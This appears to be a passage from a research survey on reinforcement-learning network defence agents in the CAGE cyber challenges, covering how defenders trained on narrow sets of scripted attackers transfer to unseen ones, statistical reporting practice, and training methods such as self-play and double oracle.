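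Against the stock attacker, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Two runs of the identical defender differed by as much as 14.9 points, more than three times the 4.65-point gap between first and second place on the competition's leaderboard. Against Wrecker, the standard error rises to 32.4 points. Measuring the loss to Wrecker as precisely as the loss to the stock attacker would take about 26 times as many episodes, so a test that is long enough for the training attacker can be far too short for a more destructive held-out one.

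Training adds more uncertainty than testing. Rice and colleagues trained three versions of KEEP from scratch, and the best and worst finished 126.7 points apart, although two of the three were still improving when training stopped. A defender that does nothing loses 6,593 points in this challenge, so the share of that loss that remained was 2.9% for the best version and 4.8% for the worst. This gap of 1.9 percentage points is nearly as large as the rise in Tuned PPO's remaining share when it met RandomMeander. The comparison is rough because the two simulators are different, but it shows that one unlucky training run could easily be mistaken for a failure to transfer.

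More test episodes do not solve this problem. Suppose a tester trains k copies of a defender with different seeds and runs each for n episodes. The standard error of the average loss is about

√(σₜ²/k + σₑ²/(kn))

where σₜ is the standard deviation between training runs and σₑ is the standard deviation between episodes. The KEEP results suggest values of roughly 66 and 63 points. With one copy, the standard error is 67 points after 100 episodes and 66 points after 1,000. With five copies and 100 episodes each, it is 30 points. A transfer gap is the difference between two such averages, so even with five copies on each side it would have to be nearly 100 points to stand out at the usual 95% level. An estimate of σₜ from three training runs is crude, but the advice does not depend on its exact value: extra computing time is better spent on training seeds than on episodes.

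The specialist's performance is as uncertain as that of the defender under test. Rice and colleagues trained the released version of KEEP further against a milder form of Wrecker, using three seeds. Compared with the released version, one of the resulting defenders lost 70 fewer points on average to that attacker, while the other two lost 52 and 124 more. Someone who used only one of these defenders as the specialist could have reported a gap of 70 points or of −124, depending on the seed.

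In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained every defender 25 times and tested each trained version for 1,000 episodes. They also reported the average over the worst 5% of test episodes (conditional value at risk). In security this can matter more than the overall average, because a defender that usually does well may still occasionally lose the whole network.

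The meaning of the ± sign varies between papers. Masukawa and colleagues give KEEP's score with a spread of ±1.42, the standard deviation between three runs of 500 episodes each. Other papers use it for the standard deviation between single episodes, which is typically more than ten times as large.

### Charges and dropped actions

A defender's loss in CAGE Challenge 4 includes a one-point penalty for each Restore it sends, as well as damage by the attacker. KEEP sends about 77 Restores per episode, and the penalties make up 41.4% of its loss to the stock attacker. H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical defender that also has public code and weights, sends about 37, and the penalties make up 27.3% of its loss. On the audit's test episodes, H-MARL Expert lost 50.9 fewer points than KEEP, and Restore penalties account for 40.3 points of that difference.

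The transfer gap is hard to interpret from total points alone, because a defender that needlessly restores healthy machines when it faces an unfamiliar attacker can lose as many points as one that lets the attacker damage the network. Reporting the penalty for restoring machines separately from the rest of the loss lets a reader tell these cases apart. The penalty's share of the loss also varies with the attacker, and it is only 6.6% of KEEP's much larger loss to Wrecker.

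A less obvious problem is that a defender can lose points for actions that never run. A Restore keeps a defender busy for five steps. Under the instructions, a defender should wait for one action to finish before starting another, but the simulator does not enforce this. If a defender sends a new action while still busy, the simulator discards it without an error message and records the step as Sleep, its name for doing nothing. If the discarded action was a Restore, the simulator still deducts the point. A defender that sends a Restore and repeats it in each of the next three steps therefore gets one Restore and loses four points.

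The observation described in the challenge's documentation does not show whether a defender is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their developers added code that reads this information from elsewhere in the simulator. Rice and colleagues switched off that code to see what it was worth:

| Defender | Loss with the check | Loss without it | Restores sent while busy, per episode |
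|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 187.3 | 286.9 | 102.6 |
| H-MARL Expert | 136.4 | 282.4 | 146.0 |

H-MARL Expert's loss more than doubled, although the simulator carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. The whole increase came from penalties for Restore actions that never ran. Penalties also accounted for almost all of KEEP's increase.

The size of this error depends on the attacker. Against nine other attackers, KEEP scored between 82 and 155 points lower with the check switched off. A defender without the check could therefore appear to handle one attacker worse than another partly because it sent more useless Restores. Training a specialist in the same way would not necessarily cancel the error, since the specialist may send a different number of them.

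Dropped actions can do harm when the defender needed them. Rice and colleagues added a supervisor, a fixed rule that has access to the true state of the network and orders the defenders to restore compromised machines. When it sent orders regardless of whether the defender was busy, only 60.5% of its orders to KEEP ran under Wrecker. When it waited until the defender was free, the loss fell by 172.7 points per episode, of which only 11.8 were charges. The same change reduced the loss by 25.3 points against the stock attacker. Part of the benefit came from the supervisor's own timing, because after each order it paused for at least 32 steps before sending the same defender another, even if the simulator had dropped the first. An experimenter who did not know about the dropped orders might have concluded that supervision works poorly against Wrecker.

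Measures other than the reward can help, but they need exact definitions. One is the proportion of Restores that hit a compromised machine. For KEEP, this is 45.6% when the tester checks the true state of the network. For the same Restores, it is 71.6% when the tester counts a machine as a correct target if it has appeared in an alert since its last clean-up.

Bates and colleagues use a measure that does not depend on the reward. At each step they count the compromised machines during the step and at its end, and take the larger number. If the attacker holds three machines during a step and the defender cleans one before the step ends, the count is three, whereas a reward based on the final state would reflect only two. This matters for held-out attackers that move quickly, because they can gain and lose a machine within a single step without otherwise affecting the score.

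### A reporting checklist

Hicks and colleagues name sound evaluation, with suitable measures of success and statistical significance, as one of the field's core challenges. Published comparisons often leave out basic information. Rice and colleagues examined the CAGE Challenge 4 leaderboard and the tables in four papers from 2026. None of these five sources fully stated which version of each defender it covered, how the testers sampled the scores and measured their spread, exactly what they scored, and which attacker they used. The checklist below adapts their recommendations to a test against held-out attackers.

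| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Attackers | The code and settings of every training, validation and held-out attacker, and which of them share code |
| Defender | The exact version of the code and weights, and whether it is a published release or a retrained copy |
| Specialists | One for each held-out attacker, trained with the same method and budget, with the full score matrix |
| Do-nothing baseline | The undefended loss to every attacker, at the same episode length as the main test |
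| Rule baseline | The loss of a fixed rule to every attacker, in points and as a share of the undefended loss |
| Training seeds | The number of training runs for the defender and for each specialist, the result of every run, and how the testers chose any single run they highlight |
| Sampling seeds | The seeds for both the environment and the policy, the number of episodes, and whether the policy draws its actions at random or takes the most probable one |
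| Intervals | A confidence interval for the transfer gap itself, a statement of what each ± covers, and the average over the worst episodes |
| Charges | The number of Restores sent and the number carried out, with their cost separate from the rest of the loss |
| Timing | Who moves first in each step, and whether the defender can tell when it is busy |

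## Results for defenders trained on a narrow set of attackers

Few published studies test a learned defender against an attacker it did not train on, and most of those tests lack the controls needed to calculate a transfer gap. Three of the studies below trained a separate specialist on each attacker, but one omits the specialists' scores against the attackers they trained on, and the other two report their results only as charts. The size of the gap therefore often has to be estimated from whatever comparison the study offers.

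### A different path

*Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2023) trained defenders on a small attack graph against four scripted attackers. The random attacker works on any step it can reach. The breadth-first attacker finishes every step at one depth before going deeper. The depth-first attacker follows one branch to its end before starting another. The pathfinder has access to the whole graph and takes the shortest route to each target. The defender blocks steps by switching on defences, which it cannot switch off again, and it loses a point per time step for each one that is on. The detector wrongly reports 10% of untouched steps as compromised and misses 10% of compromised ones.

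One defender trained against each attacker, and another trained against a random mixture of them. The experiment was repeated with three seeds, and each defender was tested for 500 episodes. Among the single-attacker defenders, the one trained against the breadth-first attacker scored best against its own attacker but did significantly worse against the others. The one trained against the depth-first attacker scored worst against its own attacker and did much better against the others.

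Differences in attacker strength could produce this pattern, so the average over all attackers is more informative. On that average, the breadth-first specialist was the weak defender, and the defenders that had not trained on the breadth-first attacker did not differ significantly from one another. The breadth-first attacker, which is slow and thorough, seems to have been a poor one to train on. However, the problem was very small, with episodes of about nine steps, and the charts do not show the score for each pair of attackers.

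*General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (GACD) ran a similar test in CAGE Challenge 2. Its defender takes the network as input in the form of a graph, with machines and subnets as nodes. The paper gives no matched scores for its two specialists, so the closest comparisons are with other defenders it tested. It also omits the number of episodes in the specialists' test.

| Defender | Training attackers | Loss to B-line | Loss to Meander |
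|---|---|---|---|
| GACD, variant M2 | Meander only | 15.93 ± 5.24 | Not reported |
| GACD, variant M2 | B-line only | Not reported | 20.76 ± 14.52 |
| GACD, variant M3 | Both | 41.78 ± 20.17 | 20.49 ± 10.48 |
| Cardiff's networks | One network per attacker | 13.23 ± 4.24 | 16.28 ± 3.82 |

M3 is not a usable control. It lost 26 points more to B-line than the M2 defender that had never met B-line, so the difference between the two variants must outweigh any benefit from training on both attackers. (M2 learns its representation of the network together with its policy, while M3 learns the representation first and then keeps it fixed.)

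The networks from Cardiff University's entry to the original competition are a better stand-in for the missing specialists. The GACD researchers trained one for each attacker, with the same number of training steps as their own defender. With these networks as the baseline, the transfer gap is about 2.7 points from Meander to B-line and 4.5 points from B-line to Meander, each less than 0.5% of the undefended loss over 100 steps. The estimate is rough because the two methods differ, and a GACD specialist might have done better or worse than Cardiff's against its own attacker.

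The ± figures appear to be standard deviations between episodes, as in the paper's other tables. The B-line specialist's losses to Meander have a standard deviation of 14.52, compared with 3.82 for the Cardiff network that trained on Meander. The specialist may therefore handle Meander well in most episodes and badly in a few. This spread makes its average less certain. If the test used 50 episodes, as some others in the paper did, the standard error would be about 2 points, nearly half the estimated gap.

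*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes another defender that represents the network as a graph. The paper's single-attacker tests include the matched scores that are missing for GACD, but it shows them only in a chart. The text describes the scores against the unseen attacker only as comparable to those of HPPO, the weakest of the six learned defenders that Wolk and colleagues tested against Meander. That suggests a larger gap than the GACD figures do.

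In the same experiment, the specialist trained only on Meander did slightly worse against Meander than the defender trained on both attackers. The paper's explanation is that training on both produced a stronger general policy, while the specialist settled on one that was only locally optimal. If so, a transfer gap measured against the specialist would understate how much better a defender could do. But the difference was small and could also be due to luck in training.

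In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) moved the test to a cyber range, which runs networks of virtual machines for security exercises. Their network had 37 machines, some with simulated users who exchanged emails and opened files. An automated tool named Lore attacked the network for two hours per episode. In its Guided configuration, Lore ignores machines off the fastest path to a payroll machine. In its Exploratory configuration, it picks machines more randomly and has more techniques. Lore starts on a machine that the defender can neither see nor clean, much as the attacker does in CAGE Challenge 2.

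The defender can shut a machine down or block its traffic to other subnets. Its loss is the sum of an attack cost, for machines that Lore controls, and a defence cost, for machines that users can no longer reach. Two learned defenders were trained entirely in a simulator, against several attacker policies, entry points and network layouts. One was also trained with false and missed alerts, each at a rate of 1%. Both Lore configurations were new to these defenders, but so was real software. The study also has no specialist defender trained on either configuration.

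The researchers ran 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender. Five people with experience in log analysis did the same task, two against Exploratory and three against Guided. The table shows the average losses with simulated users present, and the shares are calculated from those losses.

| Defender | Loss to Exploratory | Share of undefended loss | Loss to Guided | Share of undefended loss |
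|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 100% | 2,883 | 100% |
| Learned, trained with false alerts | 8,597 | 79% | 5,812 | 202% |
| Learned, trained without false alerts | 14,270 | 131% | 13,205 | 458% |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 | 112% | 9,525 | 330% |
| People | 2,875 | 26% | 2,956 | 103% |

The choice of attacker affected the scores more than any other factor the researchers varied. Every automated defender did better against Guided in raw points but worse relative to the undefended loss, because Guided takes few valuable machines and a defender can easily lose more by shutting machines down than by doing nothing. No defender in the table, human or automated, beat doing nothing against Guided when users were present.

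The penalties that the study sets for attacks and downtime are enough to explain this reversal, so it does not show that the learned defenders failed to transfer from one attack path to another. The fixed rule, which shuts down or isolates whatever an alert points to, was not trained on any attacker, and its share also tripled. The samples are also small, with only seven or eight episodes for each automated defender in each of the four combinations of attacker and user activity.

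### A slower or quieter attacker

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* also contains the clearest test of attacker speed. It introduces Sleepy-B-line and Sleepy-Meander, which are identical to the ordinary scripts except that they have a 50% chance of doing nothing at each step. The paper presents them as a stand-in for a slower, human intruder. A person would not pause at random with the same probability at every step, but the change is useful because it leaves the attacker's route, techniques and goal the same.

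Two defenders faced the new attackers without retraining. One was a graph-based defender trained on B-line and Meander in equal proportion. The other was Cardiff's full competition entry, which has a specialist network for each attacker and a hand-written rule that chooses which network to use. They scored similarly against the ordinary attackers. Over 100 steps, in tests of 100 episodes, the graph-based defender lost 14.09 points to B-line and 16.94 to Meander, while Cardiff's entry lost 13.76 and 16.60.

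They did much worse against the sleepy attackers. In the worst case, Cardiff's loss grew to almost 21 times its earlier value, a 1,982% drop in score. The paper traces the failure to the rule for choosing a specialist, which misidentified the slowed Meander as B-line and so selected the wrong one. The graph-based defender, which uses one policy for both attackers, did about the same as before or slightly better against Sleepy-Meander, and lost about half as much to Sleepy-B-line as to the ordinary version.

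The study doesn't report the undefended loss to the sleepy attackers, but a rough estimate is possible if the worst case comes from the 100-step game. Cardiff's loss would then have risen from 16.60 to about 346 points. A half-speed Meander gets about as far in 100 steps as the ordinary one does in 50 and spends about twice as long at each stage, so it should cause roughly twice the ordinary undefended 50-step loss of 268 points, or about 535. On that estimate, Cardiff's defender lost about 65% as many points to Sleepy-Meander as an undefended network would have, compared with 1.7% for the ordinary Meander.

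The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the graph-based defender's improvement against Sleepy-B-line. This attacker acts half as often, so it has half as many chances to do damage, and any competent defender would probably lose fewer points to it. The paper credits the defender with taking advantage of the attacker's slowness, but without a specialist trained on Sleepy-B-line for comparison, nobody can tell whether losing half as many points is a good result.

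None of these studies isolates the effect of stealth. The sleepy attackers raise fewer alerts per step because they act less often, but each action is as easy to detect as before. The Exploratory configuration of Lore differs from Guided in its targets and techniques as well as in the alerts it causes. In CAGE Challenge 4, Wrecker uses a mix of scans that is easier to detect than the stock attacker's. On a subnet the attacker has not yet searched, quiet scans make up only 29% of Wrecker's scans, compared with half of the stock attacker's, so the average chance that a scan there raises an alert is 61% rather than 50%. Better-hidden scans therefore did not cause the problems defenders had against Wrecker.

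### A different goal

Wrecker has the same overall aims as the stock attacker of CAGE Challenge 4, running Impact and degrading services, but spends a far larger share of its actions on them. When the stock attacker has root access to a machine in an unsearched subnet, it spends half of its actions there on further searching, while Wrecker spends only 5%.

Rice and colleagues ran the two main public defenders against both attackers for 100 episodes of 500 steps, using the same 100 environment seeds each time. KEEP's average loss rose from 187.32 points to 1,115.65, and H-MARL Expert's rose from 136.43 to 842.76. H-MARL Expert still lost fewer points, but both defenders' losses grew about sixfold.

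Wrecker differs from the stock attacker in its action probabilities and in its preference for machines it already holds. The stock attacker picks its next machine at random, while Wrecker puts 64% of the weight on machines where it already has root. A series of intermediate attackers separates these two changes. ConvOnly has only the new action probabilities, while the attackers labelled Q have both changes but put less weight than Wrecker on machines they already hold.

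| Attacker | Action probabilities | Weight on machines held at root | KEEP's loss | Multiple of stock loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Stock | Random choice | 187.32 | 1.0 |
| ConvOnly | Wrecker's | Random choice | 316.62 | 1.7 |
| Wrecker Q04 | Wrecker's | 4% | 325.11 | 1.7 |
| Wrecker Q16 | Wrecker's | 16% | 539.17 | 2.9 |
| Wrecker Q32 | Wrecker's | 32% | 773.08 | 4.1 |
| Wrecker Q48 | Wrecker's | 48% | 928 | 5.0 |
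| Wrecker | Wrecker's | 64% | 1,115.65 | 6.0 |

The new action probabilities, which give the attacker a faster route to root, add 129 points to KEEP's loss on their own. The attacker's preference for machines it already holds adds another 799 points, or 86% of the total increase, because the attacker keeps returning to those machines to do more damage.

Comparing a defender's actions against different attackers can help show whether it responded to the change. KEEP cleaned machines about as often against Wrecker (about 74 Restores per episode, inferred from its penalties) as against the stock attacker (about 77). The rest of its loss grew more than ninefold, from about 110 points to about 1,042.

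The five defenders had enough steps to clean more. Each Restore takes five steps, so 74 Restores use about 370 of their combined 2,500 steps in an episode.

The audit has no specialist trained on Wrecker from scratch, but it includes RT, a hand-written defender that reads the true state of the network and gives each order only when the defender receiving it is free. Two other results imply RT's loss to Wrecker. Wrecker added 928 points to KEEP's loss, and the audit's supervisor, which also knows the true state, recovered 67.3% of them, or 625 points, when it waited for KEEP's defenders to be free. That was 74.3% of the gap between KEEP alone and RT, so the full gap is about 841 points and RT's loss is about 275. The corresponding figures for H-MARL Expert give the same answer.

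RT's result shows that a defender with the same actions as KEEP can lose only about a quarter as much against Wrecker if it always knows which machines are compromised. But it does not show how much of KEEP's loss comes from unfamiliarity with Wrecker, because a specialist trained on Wrecker would also have to infer the state of the network from noisy alerts. Such a specialist could lose anything from about 300 points to nearly as many as KEEP. Training KEEP further on a milder Wrecker does not answer the question either, because it helped with one seed and hurt with two.

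The supervisor's results are more informative because they cover both attackers. Against the stock attacker, true knowledge of the network helped little. The supervisor improved KEEP's score by 12.5 points, about 7% of its loss, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 25.7. It improved H-MARL Expert's score by 3.3 points, with an interval that includes zero. Against Wrecker, the supervisor cut KEEP's loss by about 56% and H-MARL Expert's by about 49%.

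Two explanations fit these results. Wrecker may lead the defenders into mistakes that they did not make against the stock attacker. Alternatively, they may make the same mistakes as before, but with worse results because Wrecker repeatedly attacks every machine they overlook. Only the first would be a failure to generalise in the usual sense, although the second would harm the network's owner just as much.

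Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, changed the attacker's target. They added a database server, a front-end server and an authentication server to CAGE Challenge 2 and left all three out of the defender's reward. One version of Meander (M-CIA) targets these servers, and another (M-CAGE) targets the machines that count towards the reward. The researchers trained five copies of each defender with different seeds and tested them in 100 episodes of 200 steps.

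A defender trained on the ordinary reward protected the operational server but did little to protect the three new servers. Against M-CIA, damage to those servers was comparable to what they suffered under a defender that only watched. The defender probably failed because it had no incentive to stop these attacks, not because they were unfamiliar. According to the description of the training, it faced an attacker that switched at random between the two sets of targets, so training against more varied attackers would not fix this failure.

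The researchers then retrained the defender with a bonus for protecting the three servers. With the largest bonus and all three servers as the priority, the new defender had a worse ordinary reward against M-CAGE than the original on every network they tried. They attribute this to training against one attacker and testing against another, but the bonus also changed which machines the defender prioritized, which could produce the same result even if the attacker stayed the same. It is also unclear whether M-CAGE was unseen, since one part of the paper describes training on the switching attacker and another describes training on M-CIA alone.

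### What explains the losses

Evidence from CAGE Challenge 2 is mixed on whether defenders memorise their training attacker's path and fail when an attacker takes another route. The scores in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* suggest a gap of only a few points when a defender trained only against B-line faces Meander, even though B-line follows almost the same route in every episode. This is probably because Meander must also cross the Enterprise subnet to reach the operational server, so a defender that guards B-line's route also guards much of Meander's. A network with several separate routes to the target would be a harder test.

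Another experiment in the same paper shows that learned defenders do memorise some things. When the researchers shuffled the order in which the machines appear in the observation and changed nothing else, the loss of Cardiff's networks rose from 13.23 to 699.13 points against B-line and from 16.28 to 520.54 against Meander. The networks had learned what each position in the input stood for. Shuffling the order did far more damage than any change between B-line and Meander in that paper. However, a new attacker on the same network does not trigger this failure, because the description of the network stays the same.

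Misread alerts are the best-supported explanation, because in the case of Sleepy-Meander the researchers identified the mistake itself. The rule by Foley and colleagues is prone to the same mistake. It recognises Meander when the attacker scans two different hosts in the first four steps. Meander begins with a subnet scan, so it must act in at least three of those steps to scan two hosts. The ordinary version always does, but a version that skips half of its turns does so with probability 5/16 (31%), and the rule would misread it the other 69% of the time. Cardiff's rule may differ in detail, but any rule that relies on the timing of the first few alerts has this weakness.

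Sleepy-Meander used the same route and techniques as Meander, so misidentifying the attacker was enough to cause the collapse. The graph-based defender did not fail in this way, but it also differed from Cardiff's in architecture and in how it used the training attackers. The comparison therefore cannot show whether its robustness came from the graph representation, as the paper claims, or from having a single policy and no early decision to get wrong.

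A milder misreading occurred on the cyber range, where Nyberg and colleagues found that Exploratory Lore scans and tries to connect to office machines that it cannot capture. The resulting alerts look like those from a successful attack, and a defender that reacts to them gives up the machines without any benefit. The learned defender trained without false alerts acted in 15% of its decisions, while the one trained with them acted in only 6%. The second had much lower total losses against both configurations, even though it let Lore take more machines. The defenders' poor results here came partly from how they read alerts in general, rather than from having trained against the wrong attacker.

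There is little evidence that wrong decoys explain the poor results. When Cardiff's rule selected the B-line specialist against Sleepy-Meander, that specialist presumably placed its decoys for B-line's route, but the study has no count of decoys by machine or by attacker. In CAGE Challenge 4, Wrecker's design makes decoys an unlikely cause. After a scan on an unsearched subnet, the stock attacker has a 25% probability of checking for decoys and Wrecker has a 10% probability, so Wrecker should fall for more of them. Decoys also do nothing against an attacker that already has root and keeps attacking from there.

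The remaining explanation is that the new attacker leads the defender into states it never visited in training, where its policy is little better than a guess. This would fit Nyberg and Johnson's result. A defender trained on a breadth-first attacker rarely sees states in which the attacker has gone deep into one part of the graph and left the rest untouched, and the depth-first attacker and the pathfinder produce such states. But the study did not record which states each defender had encountered, so the link to this result is conjecture.

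Against the intermediate attackers, KEEP's loss climbs fairly steadily once the weight on held machines exceeds 4%. Each extra percentage point of weight adds about 18 points of loss between Q04 and Q16, 15 between Q16 and Q32, and 10 to 12 after that. If the policy failed outside familiar states, its loss might instead stay low up to some point and then jump. The steady rise and the unchanged number of Restores fit better with a defender that overlooks about as many machines as before but loses more for each one. This indirect evidence is not conclusive, because a policy can also get worse gradually, and the averages against the more destructive attackers are noisy.

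A direct test would compare the states KEEP encounters under the two attackers and check whether it misses a larger share of compromised machines under Wrecker. Rice and colleagues recorded KEEP's observations and the true state of the network at every step, so the comparison would need no new training.

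## Training against many attackers

Training against one attacker does not reward a defender for handling any other, so the obvious remedy is to train it against several. The simplest method picks a scripted attacker at random for each episode. The most elaborate methods train new attackers to exploit the defender's weaknesses, then retrain the defender against them. Methods also differ in whether they aim to minimize the average loss or the loss against the worst attacker.

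### Average-case and worst-case training

Let C be the set of training attackers and, as before, let R(π, c) be the expected total reward of policy π against attacker c. Average-case training looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of Σ p(c) · R(π, c)

where the sum runs over C and p(c) is the probability of meeting attacker c. Worst-case training looks for the policy that achieves

max over π of [min over c in C of R(π, c)]

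The losses in the table below are invented, and lower is better. The Direct attacker knows the route to its target, and the Broad attacker searches every machine. The route guard puts all its decoys on the direct route, and the spread guard distributes them across the network.

| Defender | Loss to Direct | Loss to Broad | Average at equal odds | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route guard | 10 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
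| Spread guard | 40 | 30 | 35 | 40 |

Average-case training at equal odds selects the route guard, while worst-case training selects the spread guard. If Broad appears more than 60% of the time, the spread guard also has the lower average, so both methods select it. The odds in a training mixture are a guess, because nobody knows how often a real network will meet each kind of intruder.

Choosing between the two defenders at random gives a better worst case than using either one alone. With the route guard in 20% of episodes and the spread guard in 80%, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 34 to Direct and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 to Broad. An attacker that knows these odds still cannot raise the expected loss above 34 by switching between Direct and Broad. This mixture is the defender's half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only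 its own.

Suppose a third attacker, Login, enters with stolen passwords. It exploits no services, so it never touches a decoy. The route guard loses 90 points to it, the spread guard 80 and the random mixture 82. Neither objective reflected these losses, because even the worst case covers only the attackers in C. Adding Login to C would help little unless the defender also had a new response to it, since the lowest possible worst-case loss with only these two guards is 80.

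### Random draws and sequences

A defender can be trained against many attackers by having the simulator pick one at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of each episode. A single policy learns from all the episodes, so training optimizes its average performance across the attackers, weighted by how often each is picked. In 2022 Wolk and colleagues trained several of their CAGE Challenge 2 defenders this way, including Tuned PPO, which trained against B-line and Meander with equal probability. This method takes little more computation than training against one attacker, but each attacker appears in a smaller share of the episodes.

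Attackers that cause larger losses have more influence on training, even when every attacker is equally likely to be chosen. Over 30 steps on an undefended network, B-line causes more than five times as much loss as Meander, so early in training the policy has much more to gain from stopping B-line. A typical sign of trouble is that the average score keeps improving while the score against one attacker stalls or gets worse, which developers can see only if they record the score against each attacker separately.

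The networks that Wolk and colleagues trained for their ensembles give some idea of how much the odds matter. The table shows each network's total loss over the competition's tests, which include B-line and Meander at all three episode lengths.

| Share of training episodes against B-line | Total loss |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80 |
| 50% | 73 to 81 |
| 75% | 74 to 109 |
| 95% | 118 to 126 |
| 100% | 474 |

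Any mixture between 25% and 75% could produce a good defender, so the exact mixture mattered little. The network trained without Meander did far worse than the small transfer gap in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* would suggest, but it was also smaller than the others and had a shorter training run, and other settings varied between the rows.

Researchers can also train a defender against the attackers in sequence. Wolk and colleagues trained a defender they call Transfer Learning in seven stages, alternating between the Meander and B-line attackers as the episodes grew from 30 to 100 steps. The stages add up to 3.6 million training steps, but the total was higher because the researchers tried several combinations of settings at each stage and continued with only the best one.

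The main risk of training on attackers in sequence is forgetting, where training on a new attacker overwrites what the network learned about an earlier one. The Transfer Learning defender trained against Meander last. Over 100 steps, it lost the fewest points to Meander of the six defenders (18.24) and the most to B-line (19.82). Wolk and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of training against Meander, but the imbalance was only 2 million steps to 1.6 million, so the order may have contributed. Order alone doesn't explain the result, because a similar defender, TL + Embedding, also trained against Meander last and lost 24.31 points to it.

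The order of training tasks can instead depend on the defender's progress. Molina-Markham and colleagues made the tasks harder when the defender's average score passed a set level and easier when the score fell. A harder task could have a larger network, more machines compromised at the start, or an attacker that departed further from its usual behaviour. With the same computing budget, a defender trained this way mastered harder tasks than one trained on tasks drawn uniformly at random. A third schedule, which made small changes to the tasks without regard to difficulty, gave higher average rewards but rarely reached the hardest tasks, so a high training reward can just mean that the training was easy.

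### Voting among policies

An ensemble combines the decisions of several separately trained policies. Wolk and colleagues trained seven PPO networks with different settings and, in some cases, different attacker odds. At each step, every network voted for an action, and the networks' earlier test scores broke ties. A larger version, Multi-Ensemble, combined five such ensembles.

Voting improved the scores against the training attackers. The seven-network ensemble lost a total of 58.62 points and Multi-Ensemble lost 57.14, while the best individual network in the ensembles lost about 73. Voting also required training many networks and made decisions slower. The ensemble took 6.67 milliseconds and Multi-Ensemble 27.80, compared with 0.27 for Tuned PPO. These delays are negligible compared with the time an intruder needs to move between machines.

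Voting helps when the networks make different mistakes. It cannot add information that all of them lack, and none was trained against any attacker other than B-line and Meander. If the networks agree on almost every action, the extra ones add computation but little benefit. If they disagree often, the majority vote may switch between incompatible plans, for example by placing half the decoys needed for one plan and half of those needed for another.

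### Self-play

In self-play, the attacker and defender train against each other, so the attacker keeps searching for whatever the current defender handles badly. This shifts the aim of training from the average case towards the worst case.

The simplest version, in which each side trains only against the other's latest policy, can cycle through the same policies. In the table of Direct and Broad, the best attack on the route guard is Broad, the best defence against Broad is the spread guard, the best attack on the spread guard is Direct, and the best defence against Direct is the route guard again. Each new policy beats the opponent's latest one, but neither side improves overall. A developer can detect this by saving old attackers and testing every new defender against them.

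Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, avoided such cycles with fictitious self-play. Each round has three stages:

1. The defender learns a best response to the attacker's current strategy, meaning the policy with the highest expected reward against it.
2. The attacker learns a best response to the defender's current strategy.
3. Each side adopts a random mixture of all the best responses it has learned so far.

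The rounds continue until exploitability, which measures how much a player could still gain by switching to a best response, falls below a chosen limit.

Their game is much simpler than a CAGE challenge. The attacker decides when to start an intrusion and when to end it. The defender has seven actions that it must use in a fixed order, from revoking user certificates to blocking all incoming traffic, and it decides when to take the next one. It bases this decision on b, its estimate of the probability that an intrusion is under way. The researchers proved that, under an assumption about how alerts relate to intrusions, some best response has the form

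act if b ≥ αₗ

where l is the number of actions left and the threshold αₗ never falls as the actions run out. The defender can therefore take the mildest measure on weaker evidence than it needs for cutting off the network. The result also reduces the search to seven thresholds for the defender and 14 for the attacker, which makes repeated best responses affordable.

Hammar and Stadler estimated the alert statistics on an emulated network of 31 devices, trained the strategies in a simulator, and evaluated them on the emulated network. They report that their algorithm outperformed a leading alternative in this game. A revised version of the paper appears in Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025).

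The attacker in this game sees everything the defender sees, including the alerts and the defender's past actions, but adapts only its timing. Once an intrusion starts, its commands follow a fixed script. The formula for b includes the attacker's strategy, so the defender has to assume a strategy before it can interpret an alert, and b may be wrong if the attacker's timing differs from that assumption. An exact equilibrium strategy still guarantees a minimum expected reward against every timing strategy the model allows, but not against attackers outside the model.

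This approach is harder to apply to richer games. Wolk and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Hammar and Stadler had earlier combined self-play with a pool of past opponents, but had struggled to converge on an optimal policy against an attacker that adapts.

### Growing a population of attackers

The double oracle method chooses the mixture of past policies by calculation. It keeps a list of defenders and a list of attackers, and repeats three steps:

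1. Run every defender against every attacker, put the average losses in a table and calculate its Nash equilibrium, which gives the odds for drawing each defender and each attacker.
2. Train a new defender against attackers drawn at those odds, and a new attacker against defenders drawn at those odds.
3. Add each new policy to its list if it does better than the current mixture. If neither does, stop.

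An "oracle" is the procedure that supplies the best response in the second step. When reinforcement learning supplies an approximate best response, researchers often call the method policy-space response oracles. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) applied it to deciding which alerts to investigate, with the stopping rule given above. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) applied it to defenders that keep changing a system's configuration to confuse attackers.

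The earlier example shows how a population grows. Suppose the defender's list starts with the route guard and the spread guard, and the attacker's list starts with Direct and Broad. The equilibrium loss is then 34. The attacker's oracle next finds Login, which raises the loss by 48, to 82. In the following round, the attacker's equilibrium mix puts all its weight on Login, and the defender's oracle trains a password guard, a new policy that watches for unusual logins.

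| Defender | Loss to Direct | Loss to Broad | Loss to Login | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route guard | 10 | 50 | 90 | 8% |
| Spread guard | 40 | 30 | 80 | 32% |
| Password guard | 50 | 50 | 18 | 60% |

At the final odds, the expected loss is 43.6 against each of the three attackers. The worst case has fallen from 82, but the losses to Direct and Broad have each risen by 9.6. A defender trained this way may look worse than a simpler one on a benchmark with only familiar attackers.

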